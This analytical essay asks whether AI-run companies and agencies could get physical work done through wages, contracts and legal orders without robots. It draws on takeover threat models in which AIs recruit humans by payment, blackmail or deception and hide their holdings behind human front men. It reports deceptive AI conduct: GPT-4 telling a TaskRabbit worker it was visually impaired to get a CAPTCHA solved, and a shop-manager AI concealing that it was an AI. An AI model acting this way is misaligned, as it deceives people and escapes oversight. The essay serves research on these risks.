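# Whether control over money, contracts and legal authority substitutes for physical capability in AI-run institutions

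## The argument that an AI without a body can direct physical work

A finance director can get a warehouse built using only decisions, messages and signatures. She approves a budget and signs a contract with a building firm, which hires bricklayers, rents a crane and orders steel from suppliers who employ their own workers. A planning officer grants the permit because the application meets the rules. If the firm abandons the job halfway, the company's lawyers sue, and if trespassers camp on the site, a court sends bailiffs.

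An AI system can also produce decisions and messages. This leads to the argument that companies and public agencies managed by AI would not need robots, because workers, suppliers and police officers already act on wages, contracts and lawful orders, and an AI can issue all three.

An *AI-run institution* is a company, agency or other body in which AI systems in practice set the budgets, make the purchases and take the administrative decisions, regardless of who is formally in charge. *Physical capability* is the power to move, build, guard or seize things directly, using robots or other machines under the AI's own control. *Indirect command* is getting physical work done through people who respond to pay, contracts or orders. The dispute is over how far indirect command can substitute for physical capability.

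### Why it matters whether institutions need people

The dispute bears on the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them step by step, without any sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that large institutions serve human interests fairly well. They attribute this partly to deliberate action, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, but think the larger reason is that institutions have always needed people to do the work and the thinking. This need is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

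Kulveit and colleagues draw their examples mostly from politics. States have needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and the paper follows the sociologist Charles Tilly in holding that this need pushed governments towards more inclusive institutions. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. Even a totalitarian government has to staff its security forces with people, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. The economy has also depended heavily on people, and pay for labour has made up around 60% of US national output for over a century.

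If AI takes over people's work, firms and governments need people less and have less reason to look after them. This can happen without anyone plotting it. Firms let AI systems choose investments, employees and suppliers because the systems decide faster or better, and firms that refuse lose business to competitors. Governments face similar pressure from rival states and from the cost of human administrators.

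But an AI without a body can take over only part of the work. If people still pour the concrete, drive the lorries and guard the gates, an institution that treats them badly risks losing their labour. An obvious objection to the thesis is therefore that serious trouble will come only when robots can do these jobs well. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI that acts through robots and other machines, gives this objection some support. It predicts that such machines will make employers less reliant on human workers and less responsive to their needs, and that control of physical tasks will worsen the concentration of power that purely virtual AI already threatens. Kulveit and colleagues' own argument that soldiers and police will lose the power to refuse also rests partly on autonomous military units.

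The argument from indirect command answers that reply. An institution can need workers in general without needing any particular worker. The finance director cannot build her warehouse without bricklayers, but if one refuses the job because he dislikes the project, she can call another. The institution's need for workers gives them a check on it only if enough of them withhold their work at once, or if those who do are hard to replace. The fact that the work is manual does not guarantee either condition.

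### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this.

1. Most physical work answers to pay, contract or lawful order.
2. An AI can wield these. It can spend money, conclude contracts and give lawful orders, in its own name or through an organisation that can.
3. People respond much the same when an AI is behind the wage, the contract or the order as when a human is.
4. The same means suffice to replace or compel those who refuse.

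Therefore an AI-run institution can get physical work done with no physical capability of its own, and doing that work does not by itself give people power over the institution.

The word "most" in the first premise allows for exceptions. People raise children, nurse relatives and help during floods without being paid or ordered to, and paid work may depend on that unpaid work more than payrolls show. The second premise depends on both technology and law, since a system may be able to write a sound contract that no court would enforce. The third is a claim about human behaviour, which argument alone can't settle.

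The fourth premise, about refusal, depends on the premise about people's responses. Compelling someone takes an enforcer, such as a bailiff, a police officer or a guard, and without robots every enforcer is also a person who works for pay and under orders. If the bricklayers refuse but the bailiffs comply, the institution gets its way. If the bailiffs refuse too, it needs other people to compel them, and so on until it finds people who comply or has no one left to ask. Human rulers face the same regress. Legitimacy, the belief among those who are to obey that whoever gives the orders has the right to give them, usually stops it for them, at least in part. The four premises don't address whether an AI-run institution would have any legitimacy, or could borrow it from the company or ministry whose name it uses.

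The argument also generalizes from one refusal to many. A single bricklayer who refuses to work is easy to replace because the others are still working. That is little evidence that an AI could find replacements if most of the bricklayers in the region refused in the same week for the same reason.

### Three tests

"Can get physical work done" could mean three things of very different strength.

The mildest test is *routine operation*, in which people have no particular objection to the work or to who directs it. Suppose an AI-run logistics company orders the warehouse, the drawings are sound, and the company pays the builder on time. The company passes this test if the warehouse gets built.

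Now suppose the same company buys a block of flats next door and wants the tenants out to extend the loading yard. The removal firm declines the job, neighbours block the doorway, and the bailiffs' union tells its members to stay at home until someone explains who made the decision. This is *contested operation*, in which many of the people the institution needs object to the work or dispute its right to direct them. We can't predict the outcome from the company's record with the warehouse. The company still has the same bank balance and contract templates, but it had never needed them to overcome an objection.

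*Self-sufficiency* is a stricter standard still. It means that AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra defines it as AI systems being able to keep growing their own population if every human died. An institution might do well under resistance and still be far from self-sufficient. For example, an AI-run mining company might defeat a strike against its management by offering outsiders double pay and winning an injunction against the pickets. The pits would stay open, but the company would still need human miners to extract any ore.

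An AI that acts only by directing people is by definition not self-sufficient, because it depends on them. At most, it could become self-sufficient by hiring people to build the machines that would later replace them. The claim that money and authority make robots unnecessary can therefore apply only to routine or contested operation, and it is worth asking which one is meant.

Critics of gradual disempowerment have pressed hardest on contested operation. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that only ever makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back, so that a trend may stall or reverse. His complaint is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, protest and revolution, and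 ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate. They expect opposition to weaken, and think people might well fail to do so because companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence policy and opinion. Jedlička's historical analogies, which he calls mainly heuristic, give a reason to expect conflict but don't show who would win it. This leaves the case that matters most to indirect command unsettled. Replacing people is enough if opposition is rare and scattered, but the regress described above becomes a problem if opposition is broad and includes enforcers.

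### Who has made the argument, and for what kind of AI

Holden Karnofsky made an early version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. He considers whether AI systems with roughly human skills could overthrow humanity if they coordinated to do so. His short answer to the objection that AIs have no bodies is that they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He argues that we should worry if a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and that a large population of AIs is in much the same position.

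Karnofsky estimates the size of the AI population using figures from a forecasting report by Cotra. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. These figures are assumptions about a system that did not exist when he wrote, and he picked a fairly early arrival date (around 2036) to keep the example concrete. The estimate matters for indirect command because hundreds of millions of skilled remote workers could earn enough to hire a great many people, though it doesn't show whether those people would take the job.

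The essay's appendix describes how this could work. Human allies, won over by manipulation, threats or genuine promises, rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the AIs' headquarters officially belongs to humans and is hard for the authorities to spot. An AI could also sign agreements electronically and wire money to anyone willing to deal with it. From this base the AIs expand into factories, robots and weapons. Karnofsky therefore treats hired and recruited people as a way for AIs to gain physical capability. He does not claim that an AI could rely on paying people indefinitely, and his essay is weak support for that claim.

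The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses the same objection on a page titled *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* It argues that an AI could get help from people by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. It cites crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, a comparison that depends on how such bosses get people to obey them. It treats robots as optional and says a sufficiently capable AI could take them over by hacking them or manipulating their owners. Yudkowsky and Soares find it plausible that a superintelligent AI would need no robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

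Some evidence supports this argument. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, large numbers of users demanded it back. Language models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model caused hundreds of people to show up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These cases show that text from a machine can get people to act physically. But going to a parade takes only an evening, the people who went presumably believed it was real, and probably few people doubt that false information can draw a crowd. The cases don't show that a crew would dig foundations in February for an employer they know to be an AI.

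The number of people needed also differs. A couple of laboratory assistants, or a few allies with clean names, can come from anywhere in the world, and an AI with an internet connection could approach a million people and keep the handful who agree. An AI-run hospital or water company can't recruit that way, because it needs people in particular trades in a particular town every day. If most of the town's electricians refuse, a willing electrician on another continent is not much help. The argument from a few recruits may be right about an AI that wants a weapon, but we can infer little from it about contested operation in an institution with thousands of staff.

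Karnofsky and the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describe an AI that seeks power against the wishes of the people around it, mostly in secret. An AI-run institution need not seek power. It may hold its budget and authority openly because a board or ministry gave them to it, for the ordinary reasons that Kulveit and colleagues list.

An AI-run company can meet the second premise much more easily than an AI in hiding, which has to find a bank account, a front man and a story that survives inspection. The company's finance department has already connected its purchasing system to a bank account, and the company could make contracts long before it used any AI. It is less simple to say which of those contracts and orders the law would recognise as properly authorised. The fourth premise is also easier to meet, at least while the courts and the police work as usual. A company can sue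 a recruit who takes the money and disappears, which a blackmailer can't do, and it can also dismiss people, evict them and call the police.

Openness about the AI's role makes the premise about people's responses easier to defend in one way and harder in another. It is easier because nobody has to be fooled, and a builder who has worked for the same firm for ten years may not care that an AI now approves the invoices. It is harder because a company that admits an AI is in charge gives its workers something to object to, while an AI that passes for a human manager gets the same response a human manager would. Openness does not affect the premise that most physical work can be obtained through pay, contracts or orders, because that premise is about the work itself.

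When an AI acts openly under authority it was given, however, whoever gave that authority may be able to take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilisation might fail, points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives and the rules. It counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic way of restoring it, and it allows that formal authority could survive after real influence had gone. For example, a board may have the legal right to switch off its AI purchasing system tomorrow but no longer employ anyone who knows the suppliers. The board still has authority over the system, but how much influence it has depends on what would happen to deliveries if it switched the system off.

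## What an AI's budget can buy from people who may refuse

### Why money works on strangers

The simplest thing an AI-run institution can do with its budget is offer to pay strangers for tasks. *Hire a human*, an El País article, reports that in 2026 someone in Porto earned €9 by walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it (Pérez Colomé, 2026). They took the job even though the advertisement gave no reason for the walk.

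People who ask for a favour usually have to give a reason the other person likes, but a buyer can get help without one. When a finance director commissions a warehouse, the crane driver may think the building is ugly, or never find out what it will store, but he lifts the steel because he wants his wages. Most of the people who contribute to the warehouse never deal with her company. The steelworkers, for example, are paid by a mill, which sells to a dealer, which sells to the builder. If an AI ran her company, only the builder and a few others would have to decide whether to work for an AI.

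A refusal by one crane driver or one bricklayer matters little as long as others will take the job. This assumes that the money is worth having, as it normally is.

### What refusal costs

A person's *reservation wage* is the lowest pay they will accept for a given job. It depends on how badly they need money, what they could earn elsewhere, and how unpleasant the work is. Someone who dislikes taking instructions from an AI might ask for more than usual or refuse at any price.

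Outright refusal raises the wage an employer has to offer. Suppose a job needs 100 workers and 1,000 people nearby are suitable, with the lowest wage each would accept spread evenly from $10 to $60 an hour. Each dollar above $10 then brings in 20 more people, so an employer who pays everyone the same has to offer $15. If half of the 1,000 refuse to work for an AI at any wage, each dollar brings in only 10 people and the employer has to offer $20. If 90% refuse, only 100 people remain, so the employer has to offer $60 to hire them all, and if any more refuse, it can't fill the job at any wage.

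| Share who refuse an AI employer | People left | Wage needed | Hourly cost of 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $15 | $1,500 |
| 50% | 500 | $20 | $2,000 |
| 80% | 200 | $35 | $3,500 |
| 90% | 100 | $60 | $6,000 |
| More than 90% | Under 100 | None is enough | – |

In general, if a share *r* of the people refuse, the wage is 10 + 5/(1 − *r*) dollars. Refusal at first only makes hiring somewhat more expensive, but the wage eventually rises so fast that refusal becomes a barrier. Going from no refusal to 50% adds $5 to the wage, while going from 80% to 90% adds $25.

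According to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026), 38% of US job seekers have walked away from a hiring process because it included an AI interview. This gives a rough idea of where real people might fall on this scale. If 38% of the people in the example refused, the wage would be about $18. But leaving an interview is a much weaker refusal than turning down an employer at any wage, and some of those who left may have objected to the interview rather than to having an AI boss.

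How many refusals an employer can withstand depends on how many of the suitable people the job needs. If it needs 500 of the 1,000, the wage is $35 even if nobody refuses, and the job becomes impossible once more than half refuse. The employer can withstand more refusals by recruiting more widely. With 2,000 suitable people and 90% refusing, the original job needs a wage of $35 instead of $60. Recruiting more widely is easy for online work but expensive for bricklaying, where the extra people need transport and somewhere to sleep.

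If all 1,000 people would work for an AI but each wanted an extra $5 an hour, hiring 100 of them would take a wage of $20, the same as if half refused outright. The employer couldn't tell from that wage which case it faced. Hiring 500 would take $40 if everyone were mildly reluctant, but $60 if half refused. So an AI that hires a few people at a modest premium has learned little about how many would refuse to work for it altogether.

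The example treats each person's refusal as independent, but in a contested operation, a picket line or an angry town can turn willing workers into refusers within a week. It also assumes the employer can pay whatever the job requires. A company whose rivals hire at $15 may go bankrupt at $20, long before it runs out of willing people, while a public agency or a monopoly can afford to raise wages much further when people refuse.

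### A marketplace where AI agents hire people

The closest thing to a direct trial of an AI's spending power is RentAHuman, a website that software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, can post jobs there, choose among the applicants and pay them. Early offers included $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and $5 for photos of things an AI might find fascinating or confusing, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick.

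Many people signed up to be hired by AI agents on Rent-a-Human. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported more than 81,000 registered workers and about 80 active agents shortly after the launch. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) gives the platform's own count of 539,000 workers two weeks after launch.

Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 job posts publicly visible on 20 February. Excluding two joke offers of about $1 million each, pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25. The posts had attracted 50,953 applications (a breakdown elsewhere in the paper adds up to only 29,953), and the median post had 29 applications. Over 90% of the jobs could be done remotely, so the applications are better evidence of the supply of people for short tasks done by phone than of the supply of bricklayers.

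Of the 303 posts Mehta and Deshkumar examined, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which let software use the site without a web browser. These channels were an ordinary programming interface and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. The other 204 posts came through the normal web page.

A programmatic channel doesn't prove that an autonomous AI was hiring. A person can write a script that posts a job every half-minute, or tell an AI agent exactly what to post and approve each advertisement. There is good evidence that software did much of the posting. One account published 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and several accounts reused near-identical titles. Some posts told workers to send their results to an address that always refers to the computer it is used on, which looks like program output that nobody proofread. But we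 can't tell from this whether a person or an AI decided that the job was worth doing. The count could also miss some software, because an AI operating a web browser would look like a human visitor.

In one post, an account called Clawdia asked for someone to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining that it needed a body, and got 31 applications. An AI quite possibly came up with both ideas, but the accounts' owners may have come up with them as jokes.

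The workers had no reliable way to tell whether an employer was an AI. The site labeled the employer "human" on 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. The applications are therefore weak evidence that people respond to an AI much as they respond to a human. Everyone who registered had joined a site that advertised AI employers, so they presumably didn't mind the idea, but people who would refuse to work for an AI had no reason to sign up.

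Workers seem to have done very little of the work on offer. Of the 303 posts, 168 were still open, 50 had been cancelled and 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of those 37 listed no workers. Mehta and Deshkumar also write that 295 of the 303 posts were wholly or partly filled, which contradicts these figures. That number appears to be the count of workers taken on, out of 12,049 places.

Payment was a problem too. RentAHuman uses escrow, holding an employer's money until the employer approves the work. One of the two researchers tested this by applying for a job that involved following an Instagram page. He sent a screenshot to prove he had followed it, but the employer never accepted his application and never paid. Escrow couldn't help him because the employer got what it wanted before hiring anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that the same trick explains the 35 "completed" jobs without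 workers. One test is weak evidence for this, since an employer may also close a post after giving up on it.

The study focuses mainly on abuse. Its screening rules flagged 52 posts, and the two researchers judged 51 of them abusive, mostly because they sought help with fraud or manipulation. Several of these posts drew dozens of applicants. This supports the claim that sellers need not know or share the buyer's purpose, though applying for a job does not commit anyone to doing it.

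According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his services on the site at $5 an hour for two days, and no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, which put him off. This is only one reporter's reaction, but a human manager who nagged like this would also lose applicants, so some people who seem to be refusing to work for an AI may be objecting to bad management.

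### What changed later in 2026

By late 2026, RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles. But Liteplo told Pérez Colomé in October that people who run or use agents, rather than the agents themselves, post most of the jobs. His claim is credible because he has a commercial reason to say the opposite.

The best later data come from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026). YeckehZaare collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept 779 after removing advertisements and other irrelevant posts. Of these, 676 were labelled "human" and 72 had a label that named or linked to an agent or bot. Nobody outside the platform can verify these labels, and the February data are a good reason to distrust them. The 72 listings also came from only 20 employer names, so a few enthusiasts could account for most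 of them.

About half of the 779 jobs required the worker to do something in the physical world, including 75% of the agent-labelled listings and 45% of the human-labelled ones. We would expect this difference if agents buy the work they can't do themselves. But 30 of the 72 agent-labelled listings were for research fieldwork, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis to test on new data.

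Workers seem to have become less eager, or at least harder to find for a given job. In February the median post had 29 applications, but in May only 52% of the sampled listings showed any. The two samples cover different mixes of jobs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Two rival sites that YeckehZaare searched were doing even worse. One had a single listing and the other had none, and in August they had four between them.

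An AI can also request work from a conventional company that passes it to people, and this arrangement may matter more. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, a Bulgarian summary of CNBC reporting, describes companies that sell AI personal assistants and pass difficult tasks to human workers. One of them, Duckbill, lets other developers connect their software to its network of workers. An AI-run institution would probably buy most of its labour this way, from firms that already have workers and payrolls.

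A second of these companies, Wajo, uses people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites set to keep automated visitors out. The best-known early case of an AI getting help from a hired stranger also involved a CAPTCHA. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether an early version could acquire resources on its own. In one test, it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

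In the test, a researcher carried out the model's instructions because it couldn't operate a web browser, and a researcher had also suggested TaskRabbit. The test showed that a language model could hold a conversation with a hired worker and lie to him when he became suspicious. But the worker believed he was helping a human, so we can't tell from this test whether he would have worked for an AI that said it was one.

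### Getting hold of the money

An AI needs an account to pay anyone. Banks must establish who a customer is before opening one, and they expect a human being or an organisation with identifiable people behind it. An AI is neither, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises the AI that hires through RentAHuman as a person.

An AI could receive and spend cryptocurrency without proving its identity to a bank or anyone else. A cryptocurrency wallet consists of a pair of cryptographic keys, which a program can generate in moments, and whoever holds the private key can send the money. The AI would still need someone to put money in the wallet, either as a gift or as payment for something it sold.

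Payment to a crypto wallet also leaves the worker with part of the difficulty. A bricklayer paid in cryptocurrency has to convert it into money his landlord accepts, usually through an exchange that checks his identity. The News International noted that RentAHuman initially required workers to connect a wallet and that reportedly few had done so. The site soon offered other payment methods, and heise online's *Rent a human* lists the payment company Stripe and platform credit alongside crypto wallets. Although a cryptocurrency engineer built the site for AI agents, 290 of the 303 posts in the February study gave their price in dollars or euros.

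An AI-run company hardly needs a wallet, since it already has a bank account. It has one because its human founders or directors passed the checks. But this account is a weak point in a dispute. The company can usually use money to get around scattered refusals, such as a bricklayer walking out and delaying one wall. If the bank freezes the account, though, everyone's wages stop on the same day. The company could move to another bank, if one will accept it and it can get its money out of the first.

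### Checking the work

An employer also has to know whether it got what it paid for. On RentAHuman, the worker sends proof, the employer or its agent reviews it, and the platform then releases the money. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes photos or location data that trigger an automatic payout. In YeckehZaare's sample, employers asked for a photo in 37% of the listings, a video in 27% and something that identified the worker in 31%.

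A photo is good enough to confirm that a man is holding a sign. It is much less useful for checking a foundation, because it shows the grey surface but not the steel underneath. Human managers have the same difficulty and send an inspector. An AI can hire one too, but then it has to decide whether to believe him, and he may be friends with the builder. It could hire a second inspector who doesn't know the first, or fit sensors that the builder can't reach. These measures cost money, so, like moderate refusal, they make the work more expensive before they make it impossible.

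The AI may also misunderstand what it is buying. One customer of Dazzle, another of the assistant companies in Vesti.bg's account, wanted a roof replaced, a broken window repaired and a glass table top bought. The AI confused the types of glass and began to consider whether the table top would fit the window. A human worker quickly spotted the mistake. Otherwise, the customer could have ended up with the wrong glass in the window, even if the order had been filled exactly as written.

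If an unknown employer demands strict proof of work before paying, the worker may do the job and receive nothing, as the researcher with the Instagram page did. Sensible workers will ask for more money to cover that risk, or choose a customer they know. A company with a good record of paying its builders therefore has an advantage over an anonymous agent, and lasting employment with regular wages reduces the risk further.

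### Scarce skills and things people will not sell

Money attracts skilled people. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Outlier, a platform on which people evaluate the answers of AI systems, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. At such rates, an AI with a large budget could probably get a medical opinion at any hour.

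The doctors can do this from home, though, so the platform can recruit them anywhere in the country, whereas an anaesthetist has to be in the operating theatre. If a hospital needs three anaesthetists on duty and only four live within reach, two refusals close the theatre, even if the other two would work for the usual fee. Refusal becomes a barrier here at 50%, compared with over 90% in the example of the 1,000 workers, and training a new anaesthetist takes years. Liteplo says RentAHuman's jobs are basic because the company is concentrating on tasks anyone can do. That is a sensible way to start a marketplace, but it means the site has mostly bought the labour that is easiest to replace.

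People also refuse to sell some things at any price, and other things stop being what the buyer wanted once somebody pays for them. Many people would not evict their own parents for any wage. A witness who takes money for his testimony is no longer much use as an honest witness. The law forbids some sales, such as the sale of votes, which makes them risky and expensive but not impossible.

People differ in what they will refuse to do for money. Rogers writes in *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026) that he once sold his blood plasma for $35 a vial; others would never consider it. An employer that needs any hundred people out of a thousand can hire those who mind least. It can't do so when the job requires one particular person's consent, such as the signature of the only engineer who knows whether a dam is safe.

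## How contracts let an AI manager direct employees

Most people don't sell their work one task at a time. The crane driver at the warehouse agreed to turn up on weekdays and lift whatever the site manager pointed at, in return for a weekly wage rather than a price for each lift. An AI-run institution that can use contracts like his doesn't have to find a willing stranger for every task, whereas the employers on RentAHuman do. The driver accepts the job once and then keeps following instructions unless he decides to leave.

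### A wage for a range of instructions

Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because buying on the market has costs beyond the price itself. The buyer has to find a seller, learn the going price and settle the terms for each purchase. An employment contract replaces this series of bargains with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits and the employer decides the details later.

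Herbert Simon modeled this idea mathematically in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). He compared a sales contract, which fixes the task in advance, with an employment contract, which fixes a wage and a set of tasks the worker will accept. The employer picks a task from the set once it knows what it needs.

For example, suppose a warehouse will need either unloading or stocktaking tomorrow, with equal chances. The needed task will be worth $200 to the employer, and the other will be worth $80. The worker would do a day's unloading for $100 or a day's stocktaking for $90. If the employer buys stocktaking today, it gets work worth $140 on average and gains $50. If it hires the worker for the day and chooses the task in the morning, it always gets the $200 task. The worker will want $100 because he might end up unloading, but the employer still gains $100 instead of $50.

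The worker's price depends on the worst task he thinks the employer might assign. If he suspects it will send him to clear the drains, which he wouldn't do for less than $180, he will demand either $180 or a contract that excludes that work. At $180 the employer gains only $20 and would do better to contract for stocktaking in advance.

People who have had several human managers can roughly predict what the next one will ask of them. They may not be able to predict what an AI manager will ask, which gives them a reason to want more pay or a shorter list of duties even if they do not object to AI itself. An AI manager with a long record of reasonable requests would remove that reason.

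Chester Barnard, a telephone company executive, described the same arrangement from the worker's side. In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), he wrote that each person has a *zone of indifference*, a range of orders he will follow without asking whether the person giving them has the authority to do so. A shop assistant will restock the candles without thinking, but she may well stop to think if her manager tells her to throw out an old man who has come in to get warm.

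Barnard's zone of indifference is the range of orders a worker accepts without questioning them. The premise that people respond much the same to an AI manager holds if this zone stays the same size when an AI gives the orders. An order to restock candles probably falls inside the zone either way, so routine operation is a weak test of the premise. Orders near the edge of the zone matter more, because those are the ones where the worker wants to know who made the decision and why.

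### What the contract leaves open

No contract covers everything that might happen. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart use the term *residual rights of control* for the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves open, and they assign those rights to the asset's owner. If a haulier and a customer never discussed whether the lorry may carry gravel, the lorry's owner decides.

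An AI manager has a weak position under this theory because it usually owns nothing. It decides what the shop sells because the owner lets it, and the owner can overrule it. The institution as a whole is in a stronger position because the company owns the building, the machines and the stock, so a dismissed worker leaves without what he needs to carry on his trade.

An employer can't compel a worker's care and attention. Workers who want to press a grievance without striking sometimes *work to rule*, doing exactly what the rules require and nothing more. James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), gives the example of Parisian taxi drivers who bring the city's traffic to a standstill by obeying the entire traffic code. The drivers normally keep traffic moving by judging when to ignore the code. Neither a manager nor a court can do much about workers who are following the rules.

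An AI that makes strange mistakes depends on its employees' judgement more than most managers do. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays the lab's account of Mona's purchases, which included 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The baristas put the odder purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Baristas with a grievance could have followed the suggestion without mentioning the risk.

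### The price of obedience

Managers can't watch everyone, so a worker who slacks off will often get away with it. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how much an employer must then pay to get real effort, in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984). Their condition is that workers will make the effort only if

*w* ≥ *rV* + (*r* + *b* + *q*)*e*/*q*

where, taking a week as the unit of time,

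- *w* is the weekly wage;
- *r* is the rate at which the worker discounts the future;
- *V* is the value to the worker, in dollars, of being unemployed, including the prospect of finding another job;
- *b* is the chance that the job ends for some reason other than slacking;
- *q* is the chance that the employer catches and dismisses a worker who is slacking;
- *e* is what the effort costs the worker, in dollars.

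Slacking for a week saves the worker *e* and carries a chance *q* of losing the job, so he will work only if having the job is worth at least *e*/*q* more to him than being unemployed. The wage must therefore match what he could expect without the job (*rV*), compensate him for the effort (*e*), and add a premium of (*r* + *b*)*e*/*q* to make the job worth keeping.

If *r* is 0.001, *b* is 0.01 and *e* is $200 a week, the wage above *rV* depends on the chance of getting caught as follows.

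| Weekly chance of catching a slacker (*q*) | How much the job must be worth to the worker (*e*/*q*) | Wage needed above *rV* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $20,000 | $420 |
| 0.1 | $2,000 | $222 |
| 0.5 | $400 | about $204 |

An AI can watch every camera and read every timesheet at very little cost, so it could raise *q* a lot and pay workers less for the same obedience. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in *q*. Raising *q* from 0.01 to 0.1 saves $198 a week per worker, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 saves about $18, so a company whose foremen already monitor workers well has little to gain.

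Resentment could easily wipe out the smaller saving. Suppose closer monitoring raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.5 but makes the job more unpleasant, so that *e* rises from $200 to $250. The wage above *rV* goes up from $222 to about $256. Any dislike worth more than about $17 a week outweighs the saving from extra monitoring. In experiments reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found that most people did less for an employer who had chosen to impose a minimum effort than for one who had trusted them.

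Monitoring also covers only what a camera or computer can pick up. Whether a nurse was kind is much harder to measure than whether she arrived at eight. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that strong incentives for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest.

The threat of dismissal in this model works on one worker at a time. If a whole shift slacks off in protest, the manager may be unable to dismiss them without closing the site, even if it catches every one of them. *V* may also rise, because a union can pay its members while they are out of work.

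### Andon Market

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, is the best-documented case of an AI managing employees. It opened on 1 April 2026 with an AI manager called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the lab leased the premises for three years, gave Luna a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop there and run it profitably. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It ran the shop using email, phone and security cameras.

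Luna also hired the staff. It advertised on the job site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The interviews lasted 5 to 15 minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) describes the attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves while Luna handled inventory, pricing and suppliers.

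Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It told the lab that mentioning this in the advertisement would confuse people and put off good candidates. When one applicant remarked that he couldn't see a face, Luna replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" One person it hired told USA Today, according to Moneywise, that he had been wary because of AI scams. He took the job anyway, but we don't know how many good candidates would have skipped an honest advertisement.

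Andon Labs is the legal employer. The law would not have let Luna fill that role, so any AI-run company would need a similar arrangement. Andon Labs also approves large purchases and guarantees the staff their pay. In its launch post, quoted by Fortune, it promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." This guarantee makes Andon Market a fairly easy test of an AI manager. The attendants had human managers to complain to and would have been paid even if Luna had wasted the whole budget. Workers without that guarantee might have asked for more money or refused to work.

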